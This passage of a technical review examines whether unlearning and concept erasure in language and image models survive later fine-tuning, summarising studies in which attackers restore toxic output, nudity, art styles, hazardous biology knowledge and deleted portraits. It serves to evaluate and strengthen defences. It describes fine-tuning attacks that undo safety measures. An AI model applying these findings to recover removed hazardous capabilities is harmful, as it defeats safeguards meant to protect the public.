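The second experiment by Rosati and colleagues shows a sharper change. They fine-tuned the models on 351 examples of highly toxic text and measured how toxic their continuations became. The undefended model's score rose from 0.24 to 0.40 at the lowest learning rate and to 0.74 at the middle one. The adversarial-loss model scored 0.00 both before the attack and after fine-tuning at the lowest rate, but 0.77 at the middle rate. The score of the model trained with gradient ascent alone rose more gradually, from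 0.05 before the attack to 0.12, 0.44 and 0.76 at the three rates.

The protection disappeared somewhere between the lowest rate and twice that rate, a range that an attacker would cover in the first few attempts. A developer who had tried only the lowest rate would have missed this and reported complete resistance. The lowest rate was also a weak test, because it raised the undefended model's toxicity only about a third of the way to the level reached at the middle rate. A claim of resistance therefore needs to include the undefended model's score under the same fine-tuning settings.

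### Erased image models relearn quickly

In comparable experiments on image models, Zheng and Yeh used a different kind of unlearning, a concept-erasure method called Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). They removed one of ten object classes from Stable Diffusion at a time, then fine-tuned each erased model with LoRA on 20 images of the missing object generated by the original model. After three passes through these images, an image classifier recognized the object in 45.5% of the fine-tuned models' images on average, up from 1.3% before fine-tuning.

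Accuracy varied widely between classes, from 91.0% for parachutes and 80.2% for French horns to 15.2% for chain saws and only 2.0% for cassette players. The table that reports these figures does not include the model's accuracy before the erasure, so the low figure for cassette players may mean that fine-tuning hardly restored them, or that Stable Diffusion never drew them recognizably.

Fine-tuning only partly restored nudity. Zheng and Yeh used 50 explicit images to fine-tune a model that lacked the concept. Afterward, a detector still found about 60% fewer instances of nudity in the model's output than in that of the original Stable Diffusion.

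Abdalla and colleagues attacked an ESD-erased model by fine-tuning it on 20 generated pictures in the style of Van Gogh, and regularly prompted it during training for a painting of a cat in that style. By step 100, the model could produce one. This is better evidence that the style had returned than a copy of a training picture would be, because the model had to apply the style to a new subject. They conclude that attacking an erased model is essentially the same as fine-tuning ordinary Stable Diffusion. Explicit content also came back quickly in their tests, and LoRA restored erased content as easily as DreamBooth did.

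After the style returned, the pictures got worse again. They resembled the training images more and the prompt less, improved briefly around step 1,300, and then got worse still. Someone who tested the model only at a late step could mistake this overfitting for resistance to fine-tuning. An attacker would keep the version from step 100, so the relevant figure is the attacker's best result at any point in the run.

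### The missing experiment on diffusion models

ESD works differently enough from loss maximization that these results are only indirect evidence. ESD trains the model towards a definite target, which Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write as

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, \varnothing, t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, \varnothing, t)\right]$$

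Here $\theta^*$ is the frozen weights of the original model, $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt, $c$ is the concept to erase and $\eta$ is the strength of the erasure. The bracketed term is the change that the prompt makes to the noise estimate. With $\eta = 1$, a prompt for a golf ball moves the erased model's estimate as far as it moved the original model's, but in the opposite direction. Training stops changing the model once it matches this target, whereas loss maximization has no such end point.

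It is hard to say whether an attacker would find ESD or loss maximization easier to reverse. A model erased with ESD still draws well, so the attacker has little to repair. Many steps of loss maximization may leave a model unable to draw anything, and it could take longer to recover. The speed at which content returns after ESD therefore can't be assumed to hold for loss maximization.

*GIFT* most clearly needs an experiment on this. Abdalla and colleagues write that loss maximization is not sufficient on its own because it can leave information about the malicious content in the model's intermediate representations. They support this with a theoretical argument and with Rosati and colleagues' findings on language models. The claim may well be right, but *GIFT* does not test it. The main text compares the full method with ESD, IMMA and an undefended model, and reports no ablation that uses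 $\mathcal{L}_{\max}$ alone.

No published study seems to have applied loss maximization alone to a diffusion model and then fine-tuned the model on the content it was meant to lose, though an appendix somewhere may include such a test. The closest is Zheng and Yeh's direct-maximization ablation, which only tests whether the model can learn a different object.

Researchers could measure how far fine-tuning restores the content without much difficulty. They would maximize the loss for different numbers of steps, attack each resulting model at several learning rates, and record the best result from each run. They would also have to train each model on a harmless subject, because a model too damaged to learn anything would otherwise look well defended. Attacking the original model would show how well the attack works without a defence. If the attacker's pictures could teach a concept from scratch,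 the researchers would also need to attack a model that had never seen it.

### Forgotten answers return after harmless training

When the fine-tuning data don't contain the removed content, there is little difficulty in telling restoration from new learning, because whatever returns must have stayed in the weights in some form. Such a return also affects people who only want to adapt the model to their own work.

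Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, tested this on loss maximization itself. They used the benchmark of invented authors and a language model that had learned facts about 200 of them. After making the model forget ten authors, they asked for each one's full name, giving only details such as the date and place of birth. They compared two kinds of harmless fine-tuning data:

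- Questions about the same ten authors that did not ask for their names, such as where a particular author was born.
- Questions that asked for full names, but those of other authors.

After 50 steps of loss maximization, training on the questions about the same authors restored none of the answers, however long it went on, even though those questions contain the forgotten names. Training on questions about other authors' names restored some of the forgotten names within a few updates, although those names appeared nowhere in the data. Yoon and colleagues counted an answer only if it contained the exact full name, so lucky guesses can't explain the result.

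The model must therefore have retained the names after unlearning. Loss maximization seems to have trained it not to answer questions of a certain form, and fine-tuning on questions of that form was enough to reverse this. Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern with negative preference optimization, the gentler variant of loss maximization, and with a third unlearning method, SCRUB. They also found that gradients from similarly worded questions pointed in much the same direction as those from the forgotten questions.

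Previously, the main explanation was that content returns when the new data share its topic. The BLUR benchmark supported this view, but its more relevant datasets were also larger, so models trained on them for longer. When Yoon and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal training steps and took the best result from each run, most of the advantage of topical data disappeared. Meaningless Latin filler text restored about as many facts about Harry Potter as descriptions of the characters did. This part of the evidence is weaker because the score measures overlap with the wording of the original model's answers. Loss maximization often leaves language models writing gibberish, so some of the rise could come from recovered fluency.

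### A more careful way of raising the loss

The return of forgotten answers might be due to the crudeness of plain loss maximization. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, tested a much more refined version on language models. Their method, K-FADE, also moves uphill on the unwanted data, but it first adjusts the direction of the step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,G^{-1}\nabla L_F(\theta)$$

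$L_F$ is the loss on the unwanted data and $\eta$ is now the step size. The matrix $G$ measures how strongly each change in the weights would alter the model's output on text it should still handle well. If two weights have the same gradient, but the output on this text is 100 times more sensitive to the first, K-FADE moves the second 100 times as far. The exact matrix is far too large to compute, so McKinney and colleagues approximate it.

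The method suppressed the targeted content with little damage to general knowledge. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous biology knowledge fell from 64.3% to 30.1%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Accuracy on a separate test of general knowledge fell only from 58.4% to 57.2%.

McKinney and colleagues then fine-tuned the model for 200 steps. Training on some of the unwanted documents or on harmless biology papers restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. Training on Wikipedia articles restored less of it, although it fully restored the models from two competing methods. This test favoured K-FADE because Wikipedia text was also the retained data used to compute $G$. K-FADE favours changes that have little effect on the model's performance on that text, so training on it may do little to reverse them. McKinney and colleagues conclude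 that their method doesn't effectively defend models with open weights.

The weight change can still be useful when the developer keeps control of the model, for example when customers can fine-tune it only through the company's interface. Adding the same change again after fine-tuning removed much of the recovered knowledge. Anyone who downloads the weights can skip this step.

Harmless training can also make a later attack stronger. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the undefended Llama model on five harmless writing tasks in separate runs. The resulting models gave no more harmful answers than the original, with harmfulness scores between 0.03 and 0.06. After the paper's weakest attack, they scored between 0.55 and 0.75, while the original model scored 0.47 after the same attack.

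### Harmless pictures and suppressed images

Image models can regain suppressed content in the same way. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, used ESD to suppress unsafe images in Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned the model on pictures of Pokémon. The outcome depended on which weights each stage of training changed:

| Erasure | Later fine-tuning | Unsafe images before | Unsafe images after | Nudity before | Nudity after |
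|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | All weights | 9.20% | 13.6% | 1.80% | 2.88% |
| All weights | LoRA | 9.20% | 8.92% | 1.80% | 2.28% |
| LoRA | LoRA | 3.90% | 20.02% | 0.74% | 5.78% |

The model that looked safest after erasure was the least safe after fine-tuning. Kim, Choi and colleagues suspect that removing content more aggressively may make the suppression more fragile. They saw even larger increases in unsafe images with SDD, a more aggressive erasure method, and in some runs up to 70% of images were unsafe. This is relevant to loss maximization, which is more aggressive still, but the comparison covers only a few methods, and they also differ in other ways.

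The unsafe images appeared early in the fine-tuning, before the model had picked up the Pokémon style. To find out why, Kim, Choi and colleagues took the LoRA addition it had learned from the Pokémon pictures and subtracted it from the original Stable Diffusion. The resulting model produced less nudity, even when prompted for it. The addition therefore seems to have partly reversed the safety training, although the evidence consists of example images.

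They also fine-tuned FLUX.1, a newer model trained with flow matching, on the same Pokémon dataset. When the prompt asked for an artist's signature, 3% of the model's images contained one before fine-tuning and 25% did afterwards, although the Pokémon pictures have no signatures. This suggests that the ability was already in the weights, but the developer has not published how it trained the model for safety, so it is unclear whether anyone had deliberately suppressed signatures.

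### Some erasures hold

In their abstract, Aladawi and colleagues describe the return of erased concepts as a weakness of all current methods, and they cite an earlier study by George and co-workers that reached the same conclusion. Their own baseline results are more mixed. They tried to erase either Van Gogh's style or golf balls with four methods, then fine-tuned each model on a series of other concepts, starting with those closest in meaning to the erased one. They counted a concept as returned when a classifier recognized it in at least 30% of images and the CLIP score came within 0.02 of the original model's.

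One of the eight erasures failed from the start. Fine-tuning reversed only three of the other seven. The golf ball returned after 50 training images in a version of ESD that changes the weights outside the cross-attention layers. It took longer to return in the version that changes only those layers. Van Gogh's style returned in the first version but not in the second.

Aladawi and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between the weights that erasure changes and those that fine-tuning changes. If they are right, this matters for *GIFT*, which applies loss maximization only to the cross-attention layers. But the comparison covers two concepts, and "not returned" only means that the classifier stayed below 30%. For Van Gogh's style, it reached 19% with the version of ESD that passed this test and 24% with another method. Training on Van Gogh's own pictures would also be a much harder test.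 In the attack by Abdalla and colleagues, it brought the style back within 100 steps.

### Deleted photographs that reappear

Removing individual training images raises a related problem, since a developer may receive new deletion requests for years. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, deleted 300 celebrity portraits from a diffusion model one after another. They measured how closely the model could reproduce each portrait right after its deletion and again after all 300 deletions. None of the updates that followed a portrait's deletion used that portrait.

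The table shows how many of the initially forgotten portraits were present again at the end of the sequence. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Method | After 50 deletions | After 100 | After 200 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISS | 2.00% | 3.67% | 4.33% | 7.93% |
| ReTrack | 2.21% | 3.29% | 10.23% | 49.84% |
| EraseDiff | 12.30% | 26.24% | 51.99% | 53.89% |

SISS, the closest method here to loss maximization with a retain term, resisted fine-tuning best of the three. Fine-tuning undid about half of the deletions made by ReTrack and EraseDiff, which train towards a definite target. ReTrack's weakness would not have shown in a test of only 50 deletions, because it looked as reliable as SISS up to 100.

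The good result for SISS is weak evidence of how it would hold up against an attacker, who would train directly on the deleted portrait. The result may not even carry over to ordinary fine-tuning. Each later deletion with SISS raises the loss on another face, which could help keep the earlier faces suppressed because faces have much in common.

Kim, Lee and colleagues could partly predict which portraits would return. Immediately after each deletion, they searched for a slightly altered version of the portrait on which the model had a much lower noise-prediction loss. Where such a version existed, unlearning had raised the loss on the exact image but left the model able to denoise a nearly identical one. These portraits were more likely to reappear within the next 30 deletions. Among portraits deleted with SISS, this measure correctly ranked a pair, one that later returned and one that did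 not, about 71% of the time.

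## What remains in the intermediate representations

The forgotten names that Yoon and colleagues brought back must have survived somewhere in the model. Abdalla and colleagues offer an explanation taken from Rosati and colleagues. Each layer of a network passes a set of activations, its intermediate representation, to later layers. Loss maximization raises an error at the output, but the intermediate layers may still encode the malicious content. If they do, an attacker only has to repair the last part of the computation.

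Both papers express this in terms of mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. According to Abdalla and colleagues, loss maximization targets the information that the outputs share with malicious inputs, but information can remain in the intermediate representations. The first claim is not true in general, because a model can have a very high loss while its output is still full of information. Information can remain in the intermediate representations, as the second claim says, but it does not have to.

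### The data processing inequality

Call the input $X$, the activations of some layer $Z$ and the output $Y$. For a diffusion model, $X$ is a noised malicious image with its prompt, and $Y$ is the noise estimate. The mutual information between input and output is

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y)$$

where $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about the input and $H(X\mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the output.

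Suppose the output depends on the input only through $Z$, so that the three form a chain $X \to Z \to Y$. There are two ways to split up the information that $Z$ and $Y$ together give about $X$:

$$I(X;Z,Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y\mid Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z\mid Y)$$

For someone who already knows $Z$, the output adds nothing about the input, so $I(X;Y\mid Z)$ is zero. That leaves

$$I(X;Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z\mid Y) \;\ge\; I(X;Y)$$

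This is the data processing inequality. The term $I(X;Z\mid Y)$ is the information in the layer that the output does not reveal, and it is the part that could help an attacker.

If the layer has no information about the input, both terms on the right must be zero, because neither can be negative, so the output has no information about the input either. Removing this information from the output only makes $I(X;Y)$ zero. The other term can still have any size, so the layer may still contain information about the input.

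Abdalla and colleagues conclude that reducing the information in the layer also reduces it at the output. Strictly, it only lowers the maximum amount of information the output can carry. If the layer carries 10 bits and the output 2, a defence could remove 5 bits from the layer without changing the output.

### A one-bit example

A very small network can test the argument, although neither paper uses one. Let $X$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, so it carries one bit of information. The intermediate layer copies the input, $Z = X$, and the output layer multiplies it by a weight, $Y = wZ$. The correct output is $X$, so the squared error is $(w-1)^2$.

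| Weight $w$ | Output | Squared error | Bits in the layer | Bits in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $X$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | $0.5X$ | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | $-X$ | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| −3 | $-3X$ | 16 | 1 | 1 |

At $w = 0$ the output is always zero and carries no information. The layer still has the full bit, so an attacker can restore the output by changing one weight. Abdalla and colleagues describe this situation.

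At $w = -1$ the error is four times as high, but the output again contains the full bit, since anyone who knows it is always wrong can recover the right answer by flipping the sign. Maximizing the loss therefore doesn't minimize the information in the output. Loss maximization is unbounded and passes through $w = 0$, whereas the denial-of-service loss of Deng and colleagues would settle there, leaving less information in the output at a lower error.

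The example also conflicts with a step in the proof by Rosati and colleagues. According to their statement of a theorem by Wang and co-workers, the mutual information between $Z$ and the correct answer decreases when a classifier's loss increases. But a developer can raise the loss by changing only the last layer, which leaves $Z$ unchanged. If the developer makes the last layer swap two labels, the probability of the right label might fall from 99% to 1%. The cross-entropy loss then rises from 0.01 to 4.6, but $Z$ still determines the right label as well as before.

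Removing the information from a layer also doesn't guarantee that relearning will be slow. If the layer has its own weight, $Z = vX$, and $v$ is set to zero instead of $w$, the layer carries no information, but an attacker can still restore everything by changing one weight. The inequality limits how much information passes through a layer, not how many training steps it would take to bring the information back. Inferring fast relearning from surviving information requires a further assumption, that the surviving layers took a lot of training and that fine-tuning can reuse them. This is plausible for large networks, but the attacks with 1,000 examples only partly support it. At the two higher learning rates, the adversarial-loss model ended up more harmful than a network with random weights, but at the lowest rate it ended up less harmful.

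### Layers that the signal can bypass

Abdalla and colleagues write the U-Net as a chain in which each layer receives only the previous layer's activations. A real U-Net also has skip connections from its first half to its second, so the input can affect the output without passing through a layer near the middle. The derivation above therefore fails for such a layer.

Suppose the middle layer always outputs zero, while a skip connection carries a copy of $X$ around it and the network adds the two. The network's output then contains the full bit, even though the middle layer contains no information about $X$. This would be impossible in a plain chain, where the output can't contain more information about $X$ than any layer before it.

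Information from the prompt can bypass a layer by even more routes, because every cross-attention layer receives the encoded prompt directly. If a defence scrambled one layer's representation of "Van Gogh", the next cross-attention layer would still receive the same encoding of those words.

The inequality does hold if $Z$ contains everything that passes from one part of the network to the next, including the skip connections and the prompt. But then $Z$ contains the encoded prompt at every point before the last cross-attention layer. Training the U-Net cannot remove information from that encoding, because a separate text encoder produces it.

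Language models have a similar bypass. In the transformers that Rosati and colleagues used, each block adds its result to a running total that continues past the block. Their noising loss acts on the result before it is added, so the rest of the total bypasses the noising. Both papers apply noising at many layers. This practical measure closes some of these routes, but the inequality does not guarantee that it works.

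### Bits are hard to count in a trained network

The one-bit example works because the input has only two possible values. Images consist of continuous numbers, for which mutual information can jump from zero to infinity. Let $X$ be a draw from a standard normal distribution and let $Y = wX$. For any nonzero $w$, even one millionth, dividing $Y$ by $w$ recovers $X$ exactly, so the mutual information is infinite. At $w = 0$ it is zero. The random noise in a diffusion model does not avoid this problem, because the noise is part of the input and the activations are an exact function of that input.

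On a real computer, rounding keeps the number of bits finite, but the result then depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Another way out is to add some noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the output before measuring. The information becomes

$$I(X;Y) = \tfrac12 \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{w^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

For $w = 1$, this gives 3.3 bits with $\sigma = 0.1$ and 6.6 bits with $\sigma = 0.01$. The amount of information now falls with the weight, as it should, and reducing $w$ to 0.1 at $\sigma = 0.1$ leaves only half a bit. But it also depends on $\sigma$, a noise level that the researcher chose.

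More fundamentally, this quantity is a poor test of whether a model has forgotten something, because it can be high in a network that never learned it. A network with random weights can preserve its input almost perfectly, so the mutual information between a picture of a tortoise and the activations it causes would be high both in that network and in one that draws tortoises well. An attacker wants to recover the ability to produce the picture from noise and a prompt, and that ability is in the weights.

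A more useful measure is usable information, which is how much a particular method with limited computing power can extract from the activations. A common choice of method is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations. Usable information does not obey the data processing inequality, because processing can make information easier to extract, as decrypting a message does. The probes that Rosati and colleagues trained on language models performed very poorly in early layers and best in the middle ones. If probe accuracy tracked mutual information with the input, the early layers should have done at least as well as the middle ones.

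### Why survival is possible but not certain

The mutual information argument shows that content can survive in the intermediate layers, but not that it must. Loss maximization also changes early layers if the developer trains them, and Abdalla and colleagues train cross-attention layers at many depths of the U-Net.

In a small network with two weights, $Z = vX$ and $Y = wZ$, maximizing the loss can either preserve or remove the information about $X$ in $Z$. The loss is $(vw-1)^2$. If the optimizer increases it in very small steps, $v^2 - w^2$ stays constant, because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, with the same factor for both.

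If the weights start at $v = 1$ and $w = 0.9$, the difference $v^2 - w^2$ stays at 0.19, so $v$ is still about 0.44 when $w$ crosses zero. Then $w$ becomes negative and $v$ grows again. The layer keeps the bit throughout, while the loss rises without limit. If both weights start at 0.95, they shrink together towards zero, the signal in the layer fades away, and the loss levels off at 1. The two starting points have almost the same loss, but only the first leads to a layer that retains its content. For a real network, one therefore has to measure what remains in the intermediate representations directly.

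### Evidence from inside a language model

Rosati and colleagues made several such measurements on Llama-2-7B-chat. They compared the original model with one trained on the adversarial loss and one trained with their full method, representation noising.

Rosati and colleagues first measured, layer by layer, the distance between the weights of the defended model and those of a copy of the original that they had fine-tuned to be harmful. The largest distances were in the last layers for the adversarial-loss model, but were spread more evenly across layers for the model defended with representation noising. They took this as a sign that the adversarial loss changes the model only superficially.

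This comparison is indirect because the distance to an attacked model includes changes from both the defence and the attack. A large change in the weights also does not necessarily have a large effect. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be certain what the changes mean, and followed up by freezing some layers during the defence.

A language model's last step converts activations into probabilities for the next word. Rosati and colleagues also applied this step to the activations of every layer, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. This shows roughly what the model would write if it stopped at each layer. The adversarial loss made the harmful texts less probable mainly towards the last layer, while representation noising did so about equally across the layers.

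That looks like the one-bit example with a changed $w$ and an intact $Z$. But the comparison favours representation noising, because its training included maximizing the loss at every layer, computed with the same conversion step. It should therefore do well on this measurement at every layer, whether or not it removed the content.

After a successful attack on the adversarial-loss model, a two-dimensional projection of its last-layer activations looked much like that of the original model. This fits the idea that the attack uncovered existing structure. But the comparison was visual and covered 200 texts, and a model that learned the same task afresh from similar weights might look much the same.

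### What a probe can read

To test directly for remaining information, Rosati and colleagues trained linear probes to tell harmful question-answer pairs from harmless ones. They ran 15,000 pairs through each model, averaged the activations at each layer, trained a probe on 80% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. They repeated this with ten random seeds.

The probes were significantly less accurate on the model with representation noising than on the original or the adversarial-loss model. Fine-tuning the original model to be harmful did not raise the probes' accuracy. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the adversarial loss leaves information about harmfulness in place and that attackers use information the model already has.

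An appendix to the same paper weakens this considerably. The probed model was an earlier version with one setting, $\beta$, at 4, whereas the paper's main results came from a version with $\beta = 0.001$. The probes' average accuracy on the $\beta = 0.001$ version was only 0.003 below that on the original model ($p = 0.065$). This version resisted the strongest attack much better, with a harmfulness score of 0.12 compared with 0.65 for the $\beta = 4$ version, even though it retained more readable information about harm.

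It is unclear which part of the training removed the information. The paper's equations use $\beta$ as the weight on loss maximization, while its pseudocode uses it as the weight on noising. If the equations are right, the version that lost more information put 4,000 times more weight on loss maximization. Rosati and colleagues suggest that loss maximization may play an important role in removing information, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it leaves the information intact.

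A probe for harmfulness tests whether harmful content can be recognized, which is different from being able to produce it, just as a person can recognize a Van Gogh without being able to paint one. A model must recognize harmful requests to refuse them, so a good defence might deliberately preserve this ability. The probe may also rely on superficial cues, such as words that are common in harmful answers, a weakness of probes that Rosati and colleagues mention.

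A better probe for relearning would target the content itself, such as the next step in a set of harmful instructions. It would also need a comparison with a model that never learned the content, because a probe trained on enough examples can learn some of the answers from those examples.

### Answers that the model suppresses

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, tested for particular facts instead. They applied unlearning to language models, targeting facts about celebrities such as their country of origin, and then identified which neurons still supported the correct answer. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to that activation. The score is positive if the neuron raises the answer's probability and negative if it lowers it.

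A model can forget an answer because the neurons supporting it lose influence or because other neurons gain influence against it. Yang and colleagues tested five unlearning methods on the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, including loss maximization with and without a retain term. For most of the methods, negative influence increased substantially more than positive influence decreased. They call the neurons that add this negative influence "spurious unlearning neurons".

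In a layer-by-layer analysis of loss maximization with a retain term, positive influence had fallen only in the last layers. The new negative influence appeared mainly in the queries and keys of the attention layers, which determine which words draw on which others. This might be relevant to *GIFT*, whose loss maximization changes the queries and keys of cross-attention layers. A diffusion model could learn to stop connecting the words "Van Gogh" to the image while its knowledge of the style stays in other layers. These experiments did not test that, and attention between the words of a text differs from attention between a prompt and a picture.

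Yang and colleagues also compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a randomly chosen wrong one at each layer, and the result is close to the case of $w = -1$. Chance performance would rank the correct answer higher half of the time. After loss maximization with a retain term, layers 18 to 27 ranked it higher only about 20% of the time, so always picking the lower-ranked answer would be right about 80% of the time. If errors are equally common in both directions, the ranking still provides about 0.28 bits of information per question about which answer is correct.

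### From suppressed answers to relearning

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 10% of the forgotten facts and tested them on the rest. For the Llama model, accuracy rose to 68% after plain loss maximization and to 48% after loss maximization with a retain term. Fine-tuning the Llama model on harmless instructions had less effect, restoring 17% and 33%. For a second model, Qwen 2.5, this restored 64% after plain loss maximization.

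Random guessing alone would raise accuracy on this test from zero to 33%, because the questions had three options and the test included only those the model had answered wrongly after unlearning. The return to 68% and the 64% for Qwen are well above that level, but the two results for harmless instructions on Llama could come from guessing alone.

To test whether the suppressing neurons were the cause, Yang and colleagues added a penalty to loss maximization with a retain term. Their method, SSIUU, penalizes changes to the scores of neurons with negative influence, so the optimizer has to lower the positive influence instead. The layers now favored the correct answer about half the time, as expected if the model did not contain the fact. After fine-tuning on 10% of the facts, the Llama model answered 15% of the remaining questions correctly, compared with 48% without the penalty.

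This is stronger evidence than a probe because changing the suspected cause reduced relearning. It does not fully isolate that cause, since the penalty also changes how far and in what direction the weights move. The penalty's advantage was also smaller on the benchmark of invented authors. After fine-tuning on 10% of the forgotten data, the score was 32% with the penalty and 45% without it, while fine-tuning on harmless instructions restored about 21% in both cases.

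### Searching an image model without changing its weights

The most relevant evidence for diffusion models suggests the opposite. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) applied plain loss maximization and other methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4. They removed ten kinds of object and three art styles, then tried to recover them without retraining the network.

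In some tests, Lu and colleagues searched for an input that triggers the content, either a new word embedding (with Textual Inversion) or a prompt (with an adversarial attack). In another, the original model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model finished the picture. They also added extra noise during generation, which lets the sampler reach regions it would otherwise miss, and had the edited model fill in a masked part of a real picture.

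The table shows how often a classifier recognized the removed concept, in percent. Of the two versions of Erased Stable Diffusion, ESD-x changes the cross-attention layers and ESD-u changes the other U-Net weights. UCE edits the cross-attention weights with a formula instead of training.

| Test | Loss maximization | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.6 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
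| Textual Inversion | 0.6 | 65.9 | 31.8 | 71.2 |
| Adversarial prompt | 6.5 | 21.0 | 16.6 | 26.8 |
| Finishing a picture after 5 steps | 1.1 | 37.8 | 32.5 | 42.7 |
| Finishing a picture after 10 steps | 3.2 | 54.8 | 36.9 | 62.1 |
| Extra noise | 2.7 | 30.7 | 27.7 | 21.9 |
| Filling in a masked part | 61.7 | 69.1 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Unrelated concepts, ordinary prompt | 52.2 | 71.3 | 70.4 | 75.0 |

Loss maximization left far fewer traces than the other three methods in nearly every test. Lu and colleagues place it among methods that seem to destroy a concept, whereas ESD and UCE seem to steer the model away from the concept. If loss maximization only broke a link near the output and the other methods removed knowledge more deeply, we would expect loss maximization to leave more traces than the others.

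The masked pictures look like an exception, possibly because the classifier saw the whole image, including the part of the object that the mask left visible. Lu and colleagues describe what the loss-maximized model filled in as showing little or nothing meaningful. In a few of their examples, the extra-noise test brought back a removed concept where an adversarial prompt had failed, so the removal was incomplete.

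The last row shows that the loss-maximized model also drew unrelated concepts much worse. General damage, rather than targeted removal, may therefore explain why it failed to draw the removed concept regardless of the prompt.

All of these tests also search over inputs, so they can miss information that remains in the layers but no longer affects the output. In the one-bit example, the output at $w = 0$ is zero for every input. No search over prompts, embeddings or half-finished pictures will find the bit, although it is still in the layer and changing one weight would restore it to the output. At $w = -1$, a search over inputs would find it at once. The results of Lu and colleagues therefore make it unlikely that loss maximization merely redirects the model, but they do not rule out intact layers behind a broken output. Ruling that out would require a test that examines the activations or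 changes the weights.

### Restoring a concept through the activations

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, intervened on the activations, though none of the six erasure methods they tested was loss maximization. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. By comparing prompts that differ in one word, such as "cat" and "dog", they found features that responded to the concept more strongly in the original model than in the edited one. They then added the missing response to the edited model's activations at every step of generation, using the same addition for all test prompts.

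With ESD-x, this brought back cats in 74% of the test images and bicycles in all of them. Adding random features of the same strength brought back neither. Nudity returned in 71% of images. Art styles mostly did not return (12% for Van Gogh, none for Monet), but Seurat's did in 94% of images. Some of these figures are probably optimistic, because Shi, Wei and colleagues tried two ways of choosing where to intervene and reported the more successful one for each case. Some images counted as successes also showed only the texture or parts of the object.

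The information about cats in this experiment came from the original model. Success shows that the later layers of the edited model can still turn a signal for "cat" into a picture of one, but not that the edited model can still produce the signal. Shi, Wei and colleagues say that the edited model may just be building the picture from what they supplied. They tested the path from $Z$ to $Y$ in the chain, while the explanation for relearning after loss maximization depends on whether $Z$ still has the content.

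The reverse experiment would test that by passing activations from the early layers of a loss-maximized model to the later layers of the original. The later layers would have to receive an empty prompt, because otherwise they could draw the object from the words alone. The skip connections would also have to carry the loss-maximized model's features. If the object appeared more often than with activations from a model that had never been trained on it, the early layers would still contain something that the original's later layers can use.

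The depth of the layer tested would matter. *HOSE* (2026), a paper on another erasure method, reports that shallow U-Net layers respond diffusely to a particular person's name, while deeper layers respond in a way specific to that person. A test at a shallow layer might therefore find nothing specific to that person, even in the original model.

How much of an erased concept can be recovered seems to depend on which weights were edited. When Shi, Wei and colleagues repeated the intervention on models edited with ESD-u, cats returned in 10% of images, compared with 74% for ESD-x. The figures were 18% and 69% for fire hydrants, and 48% and 71% for nudity. Editing only the cross-attention layers, as ESD-x does, seems to preserve more of the model's ability to draw the concept, and the same may be true of the loss maximization in *GIFT*.

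## Why a high starting loss does not stop gradient descent, and when it slows it

Removed content may also return quickly, regardless of what the layers retain, because a high loss usually has a steep slope, which makes it easy to lower by fine-tuning. A developer who pushes the loss on malicious data very high may therefore add only a few steps to the attacker's fine-tuning.

### The way back down

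In the one-number example, 25 steps of loss maximization raised the error of a noise estimate from 0.30 to 3.25. Suppose an attacker now trains on the same example with the same step size, 0.05. The slope is still $2e$, but the optimizer moves against it:

$$e \leftarrow e - 0.05 \times 2e = 0.9\,e$$

| Steps of fine-tuning | Error | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.25 | 10.6 |
| 5 | 1.92 | 3.68 |
| 10 | 1.13 | 1.28 |
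| 20 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 23 | 0.29 | 0.08 |

The developer's 25 steps of ascent multiplied the loss by 117, but the attacker needs only 23 steps of descent to bring the error below its original value. Each descent step removes a tenth of the current error, so the first removes 0.33 and the last only 0.03.

The same holds for any quadratic loss $\tfrac12 h e^2$, where the curvature $h$ is the rate at which the slope changes. With step size $a$, a step up multiplies the error by $1+ah$ and a step down by $1-ah$. In the example, $h$ is 2 and $ah$ is 0.1. One step up followed by one step down gives

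$$(1+ah)(1-ah) = 1-(ah)^2$$

which is below 1 as long as $ah$ is. Any number of steps down then more than cancels the same number of steps up. At $ah = 0.5$, the return takes only about 59% as many steps as the ascent, and at $ah = 1$ a single step reaches the minimum from any height. Beyond that, each step overshoots. Above $ah = 2$ the error grows instead of shrinking, and the attacker has to choose a smaller step size.

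Each step shrinks the error by the same factor, so the number of steps needed to bring the loss back down grows with the logarithm of the starting loss. At the step size in the example, the attacker needs 11 more steps if the starting loss is ten times as high, and 66 more if it is a million times as high.

### Steep and shallow directions

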